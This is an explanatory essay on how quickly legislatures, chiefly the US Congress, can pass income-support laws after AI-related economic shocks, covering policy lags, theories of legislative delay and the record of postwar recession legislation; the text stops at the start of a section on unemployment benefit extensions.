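# How fast legislatures can enact major social policy when AI causes economic shocks

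## What a lead time is and how it is measured

Governments protect people against a loss of income in two ways. Automatic stabilisers are taxes and benefits already in law that collect less or pay out more as soon as incomes fall. Discretionary policy requires a legislature to pass a new law and officials to carry it out. The lead time of such a law is the time from the start of an economic shock to the first payment under the law.

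AI has made lead times a practical concern because its capabilities change within months, while social laws have often taken years. Stanford University's *What should governments do about AI and jobs?* (2026) describes two panels held that March at the Hoover Institution. Hoover's director, former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, recalled asking the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li what was coming over the horizon. Li asked whether she meant in six weeks. Panellists also worried that official statistics would arrive too late to guide policy, and Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, wanted governments to decide in advance what they would do if unemployment rose quickly. A panel anecdote is weak evidence of how fast jobs will be lost, and firms may take years to adopt a new technology. But if AI did put many people out of work within a year or so, the speed of lawmaking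 would largely determine whether help reached them while they still needed it.

### The three lags

Lead time is a sum:

lead time = recognition lag + decision lag + implementation lag

The recognition lag runs from the start of a shock until policymakers accept that it is happening. A possible example comes from California, where Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, matched the state's unemployment claims with measures of how much of each occupation's work AI could do. Claims from college-educated workers in the most exposed occupations rose after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and stayed high. The tracker, a joint project with the state's employment department, appeared on 25 June 2026, about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. This interval is only a rough guide to the lag, because nobody can say in which month the rise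 could first be distinguished from noise, AI may not have caused it, and the publication of a research dashboard does not mean that legislators have accepted its finding.

The decision lag is the time from when policymakers accept that there is a problem to when a law is signed. On 15 May 2020, the US House of Representatives passed a second large package of pandemic relief, worth $3 trillion. The Senate never voted on it, and President Trump signed a smaller package worth $900 billion on 27 December. Policymakers already knew by May that the economy was in trouble, but they spent the next seven months disagreeing over what to do.

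The implementation lag runs from the signing of a law until people receive money or services. President Johnson signed the law that created Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, on 30 July 1965, and coverage began on 1 July 1966. Officials spent those eleven months enrolling people and signing up hospitals.

The lags can overlap, since an agency may start preparing before a bill passes. An automatic stabiliser has no decision lag, and neither does a measure with a trigger (a rule in law that switches it on when a published statistic crosses a set value).

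Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes a similar division for robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body. Liu's observational lag lasts until the machines' effects are reliably visible, the institutional lag until an institution makes a substantive response, and the distributive lag until support reaches the affected workers or regions. Two differences affect measurement. A formal regulatory review is enough to end Liu's institutional lag, whereas a decision lag ends only with a law. Liu also counts the distributive lag from the first measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment, so it overlaps with the institutional lag and the three cannot simply be added up. Liu usefully suggests recording coverage alongside speed, because a government may respond quickly to the job losses it can see while its statistics miss most of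 them.

### Unemployment insurance and the path of a bill

Most American responses to job loss build on unemployment insurance. Each state runs its own programme and decides who qualifies, how much a claimant gets each week and for how long. It pays regular benefits out of a tax on employers. Amounts and durations therefore vary a good deal, though the usual maximum is 26 weeks (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

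Federal law shapes state unemployment insurance mainly through money. The federal government charges employers a tax of 6 per cent on the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly wages, but reduces the rate by up to 5.4 percentage points if their state's programme meets federal conditions. Breaking the conditions would greatly increase the tax on a state's own employers, so the states comply. The federal government also pays for administration, and in a crisis Congress can fund extra weeks of benefits or larger payments. Each such law must then be carried out by 53 separate agencies (those of the states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands), each with its own staff and computers.

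The design also excludes some people who lack work. A claimant must normally have earned enough over roughly the previous year and have lost their job through no fault of their own. Graduates who cannot find a job and self-employed people who lose their customers usually have no claim.

To change any of this at the federal level, a member of Congress must first introduce a bill, which goes to a committee. Bills on taxes and unemployment insurance go to Ways and Means in the House and Finance in the Senate. The committee may hold hearings and rewrite the text, but more often it does nothing and the bill goes no further. On the House floor, a bill needs only a simple majority, and the majority party controls the timetable. Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where members can keep a debate open and ending it takes 60 of the 100 votes, so a party with 53 seats needs help from its opponents.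 Both chambers must pass identical text. The president can then sign the bill or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In an emergency, senators can skip most of the waiting periods if none of them objects.

Reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills, is the main way around the Senate's 60-vote hurdle. It is not especially quick, because both chambers must first adopt a budget resolution that instructs committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts. The Senate can then debate the resulting bill for no more than 20 hours and pass it by a simple majority. Senators can strike out provisions that have no real effect on the budget or that would add to deficits beyond the years the resolution covers. A temporary benefit therefore fits within the rules more easily than a permanent one with no tax to pay for it.

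A prime minister with a parliamentary majority faces fewer hurdles. The cabinet comes from that majority and sets most of the legislative agenda, and the government's own members seldom vote down its budget because a defeat could bring the government down. In the United Kingdom, the unelected House of Lords can delay a bill that deals only with taxes and spending by no more than a month. Coalition governments also have to bargain, but they tend to do so before introducing a bill, so a count from introduction to signature misses that time. Some parliamentary systems also have a strong second chamber. In Germany, many laws that affect the finances of the regional states need the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents those states. A majority helps only with the decision lag, and does not speed up labour statistics or improve a benefits agency's computers.

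### What to count, and from which day

A workable definition of a "major" redistributive law is a national law that shifts income towards households, through benefits, payments or taxes, on a scale that a large share of the population would notice. There is no agreed threshold. Laws that fit this definition vary widely in difficulty. A temporary extension adds weeks or dollars to an existing benefit until a fixed date, and the agency that pays it already has the claimants on file. A one-off payment requires a list of people and their bank details but no lasting institution. A permanent programme creates a continuing entitlement, often with its own tax and agency, and it binds future budgets, which gives opponents more reason to fight it.

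An average lead time across all of these would mean little. The CARES Act, the $2.2 trillion pandemic relief law of March 2020, contained about $300 billion in one-off payments to individuals and $260 billion in higher unemployment benefits, which ran out within the year. Its speed is good evidence of how fast Congress can pass temporary extensions and one-off payments, but very little evidence of how fast it could create a permanent income guarantee.

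The same law shows how much a lead time depends on the starting date. It began as H.R. 748, a bill to repeal a tax on expensive employer health plans, which Representative Joe Courtney introduced on 24 January 2019. The House passed the bill by 419 votes to 6 that July. Because the Constitution requires revenue bills to begin in the House, senators took this idle bill in March 2020 and replaced its text with the relief package. President Trump signed the result on 27 March. Counting from the bill's introduction gives a lead time of 428 days, although Congress wrote the relief package in days. Counting from 17 March, when the administration endorsed cash payments, gives ten days.

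Congress uses vehicle bills (existing bills whose text is replaced with an unrelated measure) often enough to make any data set based on introduction dates unreliable. These bills can make lead times look too long, because the bill may have been introduced before the measure was written. Introduction dates can also make lead times look too short, because unpassed bills die at the end of each two-year Congress and their sponsors reintroduce them under new numbers. The Medicare bill of 1965 took about four months from introduction to signature, although President Truman had asked Congress for national health insurance in 1945. For a law that responds to a shock, lead time is better measured from the start of the shock, with the date the final text first appeared as a second figure.

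Average lead times also understate the wait a newly jobless worker should expect if they cover only enacted laws. Such averages exclude the $3 trillion House bill of May 2020, for example, which has no lead time because no payment followed. Measuring to the first payment can also understate the wait, since that payment can go out weeks before most people receive theirs.

### Sudden and gradual shocks

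Even the start of a shock has a clear date only when the shock is sudden. If many firms laid off staff within a few weeks because an AI system could do the work, weekly unemployment claims would jump, and policymakers would know almost at once that something had happened, if not why. Claims jumped this way early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when almost 3.3 million Americans filed in the week ending 21 March 2020, nearly five times the previous record, set in 1982.

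In a gradual shock, firms leave posts unfilled, cut hours or automate one task at a time. Liu gives the example of a warehouse where mobile robots take over internal transport while people continue to pick, pack and check. The occupation survives, but there is less work in it. Employment statistics record whether someone has a job and generally miss changes in what the job involves, so the first signs may be weaker wages or shorter hours. Because a gradual shock doesn't begin in any single month, its lead time has to be given as a range.

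American data from late 2026 fit the gradual pattern, and the effects so far are narrow. Employers shed 6,000 jobs in November while unemployment dipped to 4.0 per cent, but Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the rate fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year. Employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November, 41 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. They blamed AI for 28 per cent of the November cuts, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), though a firm may name AI to make cuts it had other reasons for look better. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 cuts attributed to AI since May 2023 with 319,000 new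 construction jobs at data centres. The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. Using payroll records to June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no economy-wide displacement, but employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of less exposed workers of the same age. Slower hiring explains most of the gap, part of the divergence predates generative AI, and the researchers call their findings descriptive rather than causal. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that initial employment among the most exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 per cent. However, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates'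 unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking or not yet started.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Fairlie and Wu studied unemployment among recent graduates as a whole, while the other two studies compared more exposed young people with less exposed ones, and a graduate who takes a worse job does not count as unemployed. The disagreement still matters for lead times, because a legislature that waits for economists to settle it is still in the recognition lag. The usual warning indicators are also poor at detecting this kind of change. Slow hiring produces few unemployment claims, and the unemployment rate can fall while jobs disappear, as it did in November.

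Some senators want better data to shorten the recognition lag. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes a bill from the Republican Jim Banks, supported by the Democrat John Hickenlooper, that would add questions about AI to federal surveys and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. The bill has a decision lag of its own, since Banks introduced it in December 2025 and was still urging colleagues to back it at a hearing on 29 July 2026.

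A gradual shock can also become a sudden one. The Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The bank expects firms to keep hiring little and firing little for another year (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). If Briggs is right, years of postponed layoffs could then arrive within a few months of a recession. Congress would recognise the job losses quickly, but it might well mistake them for ordinary recession losses and respond with temporary benefits, which would run out even though the jobs had not returned.

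## Theories of when legislatures act and why they delay

A legislature can recognise a shock promptly and still take months to respond, as Congress did with its second large round of pandemic relief in 2020. Four theories attribute such delays to a lack of ready proposals, of attention, of votes, or of willingness to accept the burden of a settlement. None predicts the decision lag in months without extra assumptions, but they identify conditions that should shorten it.

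### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and others who worked on federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He wanted to know why an idea that had circulated for years would suddenly be seriously debated. He concluded that three largely separate processes, which he called streams, have to come together.

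In the problem stream, people come to see a condition, such as high medical bills, as a problem that government should solve. A statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing programme may persuade them. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and congressional offices draft, criticise and revise proposals, often long before any politician takes an interest. Proposals tend to last if they are workable and affordable and fit the specialists' values. The political stream consists of the public mood, pressure from organised groups, and turnover in the administration and Congress.

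A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Some windows open on a schedule, for example when a law is about to expire, and others open after a crisis or an election. Advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs then try to attach their favoured proposal to the current problem. The window closes when politicians feel they have dealt with the problem, when they fail to agree and move on, when the crisis passes, or when key people leave office.

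Kingdon's account implies that most of the work on a fast law happens before the shock. Preparing a proposal and getting people used to it takes years, while passing it once a window opens takes weeks or months. Medicare fits this pattern, since it passed quickly after a twenty-year wait. So do the one-off payments of 2020, since Congress had made similar payments in earlier downturns. If nobody has a workable proposal when the window opens, it may close before anyone can write one.

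The interviews are good evidence that ideas usually exist long before they become law, but weaker evidence that windows determine timing. Observers tend to identify a window only after a law has passed, and they can always explain a failure by saying the window was not really open. Gary Mucciaroni also argued in a 1992 critique that the streams are not independent. Politicians ask specialists for solutions to problems they already care about, and lobbies describe problems in ways that suit the solutions they want. If Mucciaroni is right, a ready proposal may be a sign of political support rather than a separate reason that a law passes quickly, and drafting bills in advance would save less time than Kingdon's theory suggests.

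### Limited attention and institutional friction

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones based their theory of policy change on the fact that a legislature can attend to only a few issues at once. It leaves most policies to small communities of committee members, officials and interest groups, who adjust them slightly from year to year. Occasionally people outside one of these communities take an interest in its issue. Their interest attracts press coverage and more participants, and policy changes a great deal in a short time. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern of long stability and occasional bursts of change punctuated equilibrium, a term from palaeontology.

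In later work they added institutional friction. Committees, two chambers and high voting thresholds all make it hard to change a law, so legislators ignore small signs of a problem and respond only after they have built up. Suppose, for illustration, that Congress ignores a new kind of job loss until a million people are out of work because of it. A shock that eliminates 500,000 jobs a month reaches this threshold in two months. A shock that eliminates 20,000 a month takes more than four years, and the law that follows has to help a million people at once. If 5 per cent of the jobless find new work each month, the slow shock never reaches the threshold, because the total levels off at 400,000, even though 2.4 million people would have lost a job over ten years.

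Budgets allow a statistical test of the theory. If Congress adjusted each programme in proportion to many independent pieces of information, the yearly changes would tend towards the bell-shaped normal distribution. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner pooled inflation-adjusted annual percentage changes in US budget authority (the sums that Congress allows agencies to commit) for dozens of spending categories since 1947. They found a tall, narrow peak of very small changes, with fewer moderate changes and far more extreme ones than in a normal distribution. Kurtosis, which measures how heavily a distribution is weighted towards extreme values, is 3 for a normal distribution and was much higher for the budget changes.

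Two further results link the fat-tailed pattern to friction. In 2003, Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen compared stages of American politics and found, broadly, that extreme changes were more common in final outputs such as budgets than in inputs such as election results. In 2009, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues reported that changes in national budgets also had fat tails in parliamentary countries, including the United Kingdom and Denmark. A parliamentary majority therefore doesn't remove the limits on a government's attention.

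A weakness of the budget test is that pooling programmes can create fat tails by itself. If yearly changes were normally distributed in every programme, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent in nine programmes out of ten and 30 per cent in the tenth, the pooled changes would have a kurtosis of about 19, even though no programme had gone through a punctuation. Even if the theory is right, a distribution of past changes shows how often large changes occur but not which year will bring one.

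### Veto players and the gridlock interval

Attention puts an issue on the agenda, but a bill still needs the consent of particular people or bodies. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as a person or body that must agree to any change in the status quo, which is the policy that stays in force if the legislature passes nothing. He classified governments by how many veto players they have. A British government with a majority is a single veto player. The United States has at least three, since the House, the Senate and the president must normally agree. In a European coalition, each party is a veto player.

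According to Tsebelis, change becomes harder as the number of veto players rises, as their positions move apart, and as each becomes more united internally. Unity matters because opponents can win over members of a divided party. An extra veto player adds no obstacle if it wants the same thing as an existing one. Counting veto players this way allows comparisons that the usual labels obscure. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis later compared the United States, which has a president and two weak parties, with Denmark, which has a single chamber and many strong parties. His 1999 study of labour laws in Western Europe found that governments whose parties stood further apart passed fewer significant laws. This is evidence of how much governments change the law, and only indirect evidence of how fast they do it.

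In *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (1996), Krehbiel applied similar reasoning to individual American legislators. He showed that the filibuster and the veto can keep policy away from the median legislator's position whether one party controls the government or two share it. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), he argued that the member who matters is the one whose vote ends a filibuster or overrides a veto. This also explains why successful bills usually have far more than a bare majority behind them.

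An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Each of the 100 senators prefers a different weekly unemployment benefit, from $990 for senator 1 down to nothing for senator 100, in steps of $10. The president wants a low benefit and will veto any increase. Each senator judges a bill only by how close it comes to his or her preferred figure.

```
Senator           1       41       51       60       67      100
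Normal times   $990     $590     $490     $400     $330       $0
Recession    $1,190     $790     $690     $600     $530     $200
                         |<--- no change possible -->|
```

To raise the benefit, supporters need 67 votes to override the veto, so they need senator 67. In normal times that senator wants a benefit of $330 and opposes any increase if the benefit is already higher. Senators who want to cut the benefit need 60 votes to end a filibuster, so they need senator 41, who wants $590 and opposes any cut if the benefit is already lower. Any benefit between $330 and $590, a range called the gridlock interval, therefore stays where it is. If the current benefit is $450, more than half the Senate wants to raise it but cannot.

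Now suppose a recession leads every senator to want $200 more. The gridlock interval moves up to between $530 and $790, which leaves the existing $450 below it. Senator 67 now prefers any increase up to $610 to the existing benefit, because $610 is as far above $530 as $450 is below it. An increase therefore passes over the veto, but it cannot exceed $610, even though the middle of the Senate wants about $690. If the president supported the increase, its supporters would need only senator 60, who would accept anything up to $750, and the middle of the Senate could have its $690.

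In the model, the size of the shock matters because preferences have to move by more than $120 before senator 67 will consider any increase. A recession can move them that far within weeks, but if slowly worsening conditions moved them by $5 a month, no bill could pass for two years.

The federal minimum wage roughly followed this slow version. Brady and Volden describe in *Revolving Gridlock* how Congress voted in 1977 to raise it in steps from $2.30 to $3.35 an hour, then refused President Carter's request to delay the January 1980 step. Under President Reagan, liberal senators could still filibuster a cut, but they were too few to override a veto of an increase, so the wage stayed at $3.35 while inflation reduced its value. In September 1988, a majority of senators voted to end a filibuster against an increase, but they fell seven votes short of the 60 they needed. By 1989, the wage had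 lost enough value that a new increase could become law, twelve years after Congress passed the previous one and about eight years after its final step took effect.

The same episode shows a limit of the model. The Republicans who led the 1988 filibuster objected to a higher minimum wage, but they also wanted Democrats to act on 25 of Reagan's pending judicial nominees. The model places members on a single line of preferences, so it can't represent a trade between wages and judges. It also leaves out party leaders, who can keep a bill off the floor even when enough members would vote for it. And it identifies which changes could pass, but doesn't predict how long members will take to agree on one.

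### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections, while President Trump remains in office. They will have 56 senators, including two independents who sit with them, against 44 Republicans. The House will have 260 Democrats and 173 Republicans, with two Louisiana seats going to run-offs on 12 December (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). If every member votes and all Democrats support a bill, they will need these extra votes:

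| Route | Republican senators needed | Republican representatives needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill, president signs | 4 | 0 |
| Reconciliation bill, president signs | 0 | 0 |
| Either kind of bill, president vetoes | 11 | 30 |

The president's position therefore matters more than the procedure. Under reconciliation, Democrats would need 51 votes to pass a bill, because the Republican vice-president breaks ties, so they could lose five of their senators. But overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives whichever procedure produced the bill. In *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, Stevenson quotes the political scientist Sarah Binder's view that reconciliation will probably serve as "a messaging tool, not a legislative tool".

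Abolishing the filibuster would not help either. *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), a commentary by the advocacy group Expand Democracy in Independent Voter News, names four members of the Democratic caucus who publicly oppose outright abolition, which leaves almost no votes to spare. Narrower changes, such as exempting certain kinds of bill, appear to have more support. Trump keeps his veto until January 2029 whatever the Senate decides.

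If senators were lined up by their willingness to pass a relief law, the edge of the gridlock interval would be the eleventh most willing Republican if Trump opposed the law, and the fourth if he supported it. These two senators may have similar positions. Binder told Stevenson that a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more, because few senators occupy the middle ground. A dozen would be enough to override a veto in the Senate, but an override in the House would still need 30 Republicans. A large shock that hit Republican states could persuade all the Republicans needed at once, while one that mainly affected professionals in a few Democratic cities might persuade none.

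### The war of attrition

Even when a bill could win enough votes, it may stall because each side holds out for better terms, though both would gain from a deal. Alesina and Drazen's *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1991) examines why governments wait years to fix deficits that everyone knows are unsustainable. It adapts the war of attrition, a model from biology in which two animals fight over a prize until one gives up.

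In a simple version, two parties agree that jobless workers need help, but each wants the other's supporters to pay for it. The party that holds out longer gets terms worth G more to it than if it had yielded first. Until one yields, each party loses c a month, in the same units as G. Each knows how much the other loses by waiting.

Neither party can settle on a fixed date for giving in, since its rival would then simply wait a day longer. In the symmetric equilibrium each one yields at random, at a steady rate of λ a month. Waiting is worthwhile only while the expected gain covers the cost, and at the equilibrium rate the two are equal:

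c = λG, so λ = c/G

Either party can end the deadlock, so it ends at the combined rate of 2c/G a month, and the average delay is the inverse of that rate:

mean delay = G/(2c)

With a prize of G = 12 and a cost of waiting of c = 1, the parties take six months on average to agree. If a severe shock raises the cost to c = 6, they take one month. Delays vary widely around these averages, and with c = 1 about 14 per cent of deadlocks would last more than a year. A larger prize lengthens the delay. Terms that bind for decades might be worth G = 60 to each side, which would raise the average delay at c = 1 to 30 months. This suggests that permanent programmes should take longer to agree than temporary benefits. In a gradual shock, the cost might start at zero and rise by only 0.1 a month, and the average delay with G = 12 would then be nearly ten months. Nobody has measured G or c for a real bill,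 so these figures only illustrate how the delay depends on each.

Alesina and Drazen's own model differs in an important way, because delay there depends on each side's ignorance of the other's costs. A shock cuts tax revenue, and the government covers the gap partly by borrowing and partly through harmful taxes such as inflation. To end the crisis, one of two groups must accept a share α of the new taxes, which is more than half, while the other pays the remaining 1 − α. Each group knows how much the harmful taxes hurt it, a quantity called θ, but knows only the range of possible values for its rival. As time passes without a concession, each learns that its rival is tougher than it might have been. A group gives in when

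h(2α − 1) = γr(θ + ½ − α)

where h is the rate at which it expects the rival to concede, r is the interest rate and γ is the share of government spending that the harmful taxes cover. The left side is the expected gain from waiting a moment longer and the right side is the cost. The size of the debt drops out because it raises both in the same proportion. If the groups knew each other's costs, the one with the higher θ would see that it was going to lose and would concede at once.

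In the model, groups settle sooner when the costs of waiting are higher, as in the simple version, and later when the burden is split more unequally. If α is exactly one half, the shares are equal and the groups settle immediately. A group with θ below α − ½ never concedes, because it would rather live with the crisis than pay the larger share. In a dispute over help for the unemployed, people whose jobs and investments are safe could be in that position. The model also implies that the side that suffers more accepts the worse terms, so a relief law passed after a long deadlock may be less generous than one passed early.

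France after the First World War is Alesina and Drazen's clearest case. In the autumn of 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20 per cent across the board. Conservatives wanted higher taxes on goods, Socialists wanted a levy on wealth, and together they blocked the plan. Eighteen months of inaction and rising inflation followed. A conservative tax bill passed in March 1924, but its effects did not last. Prime Minister Raymond Poincaré restored order in 1926 with a programme that closely resembled the one of 1924, so a workable plan had been available for two years before the parties were ready to settle.

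Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, looked for the same pattern in data from developed and developing countries between 1960 and 2003. They defined a fiscal crisis as a deficit above 4.75 per cent of GDP, which covered the worst quarter of their observations. In the year after a crisis began, countries without a directly elected president cut the deficit by about 1.5 per cent of GDP, while countries that had a directly elected president cut it by 1.9 points more. Governments whose party also controlled the legislature cut more than those without that control. Legal limits on the executive slowed the response. The cut associated with a crisis falls from about 3.6 per cent of GDP at the lowest point on a seven-point scale of such limits to 1.2 at the highest.

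These results support the idea that crises and strong governments speed up action. However, countries in the worst quarter in one year would tend to do better later even if their governments did nothing, because some bad years are bad luck. The researchers also report that a 2002 study of high inflation by Hamann and Prati found no sign that a settlement becomes more likely as time passes. This is some evidence against the original model, although it fits the simple version, in which the chance of settlement stays the same every month as long as costs are constant.

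American state budgets provide a test closer to ordinary lawmaking. The Niskanen Center's *Are Divided Governments the Cause of Delays and Shutdowns?* reports that divided party control generally slows the adoption of budgets. In states where a late budget shuts down the government, however, budgets are no more likely to be late under divided control than under unified control. The paper attributes this to lawmakers' fear that voters will punish them for a shutdown. This suggests that a legislature could shorten its own delays by making inaction politically dangerous for its members, for example by setting a benefit to expire before an election. The risk is that the legislature still fails to act in time, since states with shutdown rules do sometimes shut down.

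In disputes over budgets and deficits, both sides accept that they will eventually have to agree on something. This may not be true of relief laws, because an opponent of a new benefit may be content with no agreement.

### Policy drift

Opponents of redistribution can even gain from inaction, because an unchanged law may protect fewer people as the economy changes. The political scientist Jacob Hacker called this policy drift in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). He argued that American social programmes protected people less after the 1980s and 1990s, despite few formal cuts, because lawmakers had not updated the rules as work and family life changed. Other scholars had concluded from the small number of cuts that the programmes had survived largely intact.

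Congress did not raise the minimum wage between 1981 and 1989, so inflation steadily moved the policy in the direction that conservatives preferred. Brady and Volden note that very conservative members had no reason to complain about gridlock. Unemployment insurance has also drifted. The limit on wages subject to the federal unemployment tax has stayed at $7,000 since 1983, while prices have more than tripled.

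Drift explains how a gradual AI shock could do great harm even if no one decides to reduce support. If firms respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer graduates, as payroll data from Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest, many of those affected will not qualify for unemployment insurance. Spending on benefits might even fall, which could be mistaken for an improvement.

The concept of policy drift is hard to test because inaction has many causes. Lawmakers may have blocked an update, failed to notice that one was needed, or decided that the old rule was still adequate. Hacker reserves the term for cases where lawmakers knew of the problem and could have acted, but outsiders can rarely establish what they knew. Some laws are also designed to prevent drift. Congress has tied Social Security pensions to prices since the 1970s, so they keep up with inflation without a new vote.

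### What the theories imply for AI

Under all four theories, the decision lag after a sudden shock is likely to be short. Mass layoffs would turn AI from a topic of discussion into a problem that voters expected politicians to solve. They would also push other business off the agenda, shift the preferences of pivotal legislators and make holding out more damaging to those who did it. Congress would probably extend or enlarge an existing benefit for a limited time, because such bills are readily available and less contentious than a permanent programme. For Congress to act quickly, the shock would also have to be broad. If it spared the constituents of pivotal legislators, Congress could recognise it within weeks and still do nothing for a long time.

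A gradual shock lacks these advantages. No single month brings enough bad news to open a policy window or displace other issues, preferences shift too little to break the gridlock, and each side can keep waiting. Meanwhile, the existing law drifts out of step with conditions. Job losses from import competition also built up over years. The theories set no upper limit on the decision lag in this case, and in some versions the legislature never acts.

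If Krehbiel is right, legislators will respond to a gradual shock with a small adjustment as soon as the status quo leaves the gridlock interval, and make another as conditions worsen. Baumgartner and Jones would expect a long wait and then one large change. The minimum wage fits their view better, since the 1989 law raised it by 27 per cent in two steps after eight years without an increase. Advocates of help for displaced workers might therefore do better to prepare a comprehensive law for a rare opportunity than to count on a series of small ones.

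Theories differ on the value of preparing proposals in advance. In Kingdon's theory, a ready proposal is essential. In pivotal politics theory, anyone can write a bill at any time, so only the votes matter. The French case supports the second view, because France had a plan in 1924 and still took two more years to settle on a very similar one. But that case involved a tax increase, which is much easier to design than a programme for people whom no agency has on file, so it may be a poor guide to new kinds of benefit.

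The new Congress will also test Kingdon's theory against Krehbiel's. Kingdon counts a change of party control on this scale among the events that open policy windows, so January 2027 should be a good time to introduce relief proposals even if the labour market is calm. Krehbiel's model implies that little will change, because a president who opposes such proposals can still veto them and Republicans still hold the deciding votes.

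A temporary benefit may also affect the chances of a permanent one. Kingdon observed that a first success often spills over into neighbouring policy areas because it sets a precedent and encourages the same coalition to try again. In the war of attrition model, by contrast, temporary relief makes waiting easier and so prolongs the argument over a permanent settlement. Alesina and Drazen similarly argued that linking wages to prices can delay the end of an inflation crisis by making it easier to live with. A government that quickly extended benefits after an AI shock might therefore help people sooner but take longer to agree on what should replace the extension.

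## The record of recession legislation in the United States since 1948

Between 1948 and 2009 the United States had eleven recessions, and in most of them Congress eventually passed a law to help people who had lost income. Recessions are convenient for measuring how long Congress takes to act because economists agree on when they started. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, sets the start and end dates, and NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* lists them.

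### The first action in each recession

Taylor and O'Sullivan (2017), in *Have Postwar Fiscal Stimulus Policies Met the "Timely, Targeted, and Temporary" Principle?*, counted the months from the start of each recession to the government's first deliberate attempt to counter it through taxes or spending. They started in 1948 because the Employment Act of 1946 had made the federal government responsible for promoting maximum employment. They found that the government made such an attempt in eight of the eleven recessions, an average of 10.9 months after the recession began.

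| Recession began | First action counted | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| November 1948 | $25 million for public works, October 1949 | 11 |
| July 1953 | $1 billion cut in excise taxes, March 1954 | 9 |
| August 1957 | $186 million of public works brought forward, March 1958 | 8 |
| April 1960 | First part of President Kennedy's recovery programme, April 1961 | 13 |
| December 1969 | Emergency Employment Act, July 1971 | 20 |
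| November 1973 | Tax Reduction Act, March 1975 | 16 |
| January 1980 | None | – |
| July 1981 | None | – |
| July 1990 | None | – |
| March 2001 | Tax rebate cheques, from July 2001 | 4 |
| December 2007 | Tax rebate cheques, May and June 2008 | 6 |

The eight lags total 87 months, an average of about 11 months. Several are a month longer than subtracting the calendar months would give, but this hardly affects the average. The choice of which action counts as the first affects it more. Taylor and O'Sullivan left out the Housing Act of July 1949 because its supporters had planned it long before the downturn, and the tax cuts of August 1981 because Congress had debated them while the economy was growing. They also decided that extra weeks of unemployment benefits did not, on their own, amount to a stimulus, so the table shows no action for two recessions even though Congress extended benefits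 in 1982 and 1991.

Some of the actions counted were tiny. The one in October 1949 was for $25 million, in a year when unemployment insurance paid out $1.7 billion without any new law. President Eisenhower's first step in 1958 brought forward projects already funded for the following year, so it did not need a new law either.

The end point of the lag also changes partway through the series. Up to 1975, the lag ends when the government approved the measure, but for 2001 and 2008 it ends when the cheques arrived. Measuring the 2001 and 2008 lags to enactment would cut them to three and two months, respectively, and lower the average to 10.25 months. Measuring every lag to the first payment would lengthen the earlier ones.

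The lag averaged nearly 13 months in the six recessions up to 1975 and only five months in the two since 2000, so Taylor and O'Sullivan conclude that the government has become faster. Two cases are weak evidence of a trend, and luck had a lot to do with one of them. George W. Bush had campaigned in 2000 on a large tax cut, and the recession happened to begin shortly after he took office. Worried about a slowdown, lawmakers added rebates of up to $300 per taxpayer to the tax bill in late spring 2001. The bill passed quickly because the proposal already existed, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would suggest. Without that proposal, the first response would probably have been a law passed in March 2002, a year after the recession began.

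The fastest programme in the study, the Civil Works Administration, predates all eleven recessions. On 2 November 1933, the federal relief director Harry Hopkins proposed to President Roosevelt that the government hire unemployed people directly for the winter. The first of them started work on 20 November, and 814,511 received a pay cheque three days later. By January the agency employed almost 4.3 million people. Its first $400 million came from another public works agency, so Hopkins did not have to wait for Congress. He also saved time by not means-testing applicants, which drew complaints that some of the jobs went to people who needed them less.

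### Temporary extensions of unemployment benefits

Laws granting extra weeks of unemployment benefits form a more uniform series, because Congress has repeatedly passed much the same kind of law. The signing dates below come from the Labor Department's *Chronology of Federal Unemployment Compensation Laws* (2013) for laws up to 1974, Lake's *Temporary Programs to Extend Unemployment Compensation* (2003) for those of 1982 to 2002, and Isaacs and Whittaker's *Comparing the Congressional Response to the Great Recession and the COVID-19-Related Recession* (2020) for 2008.

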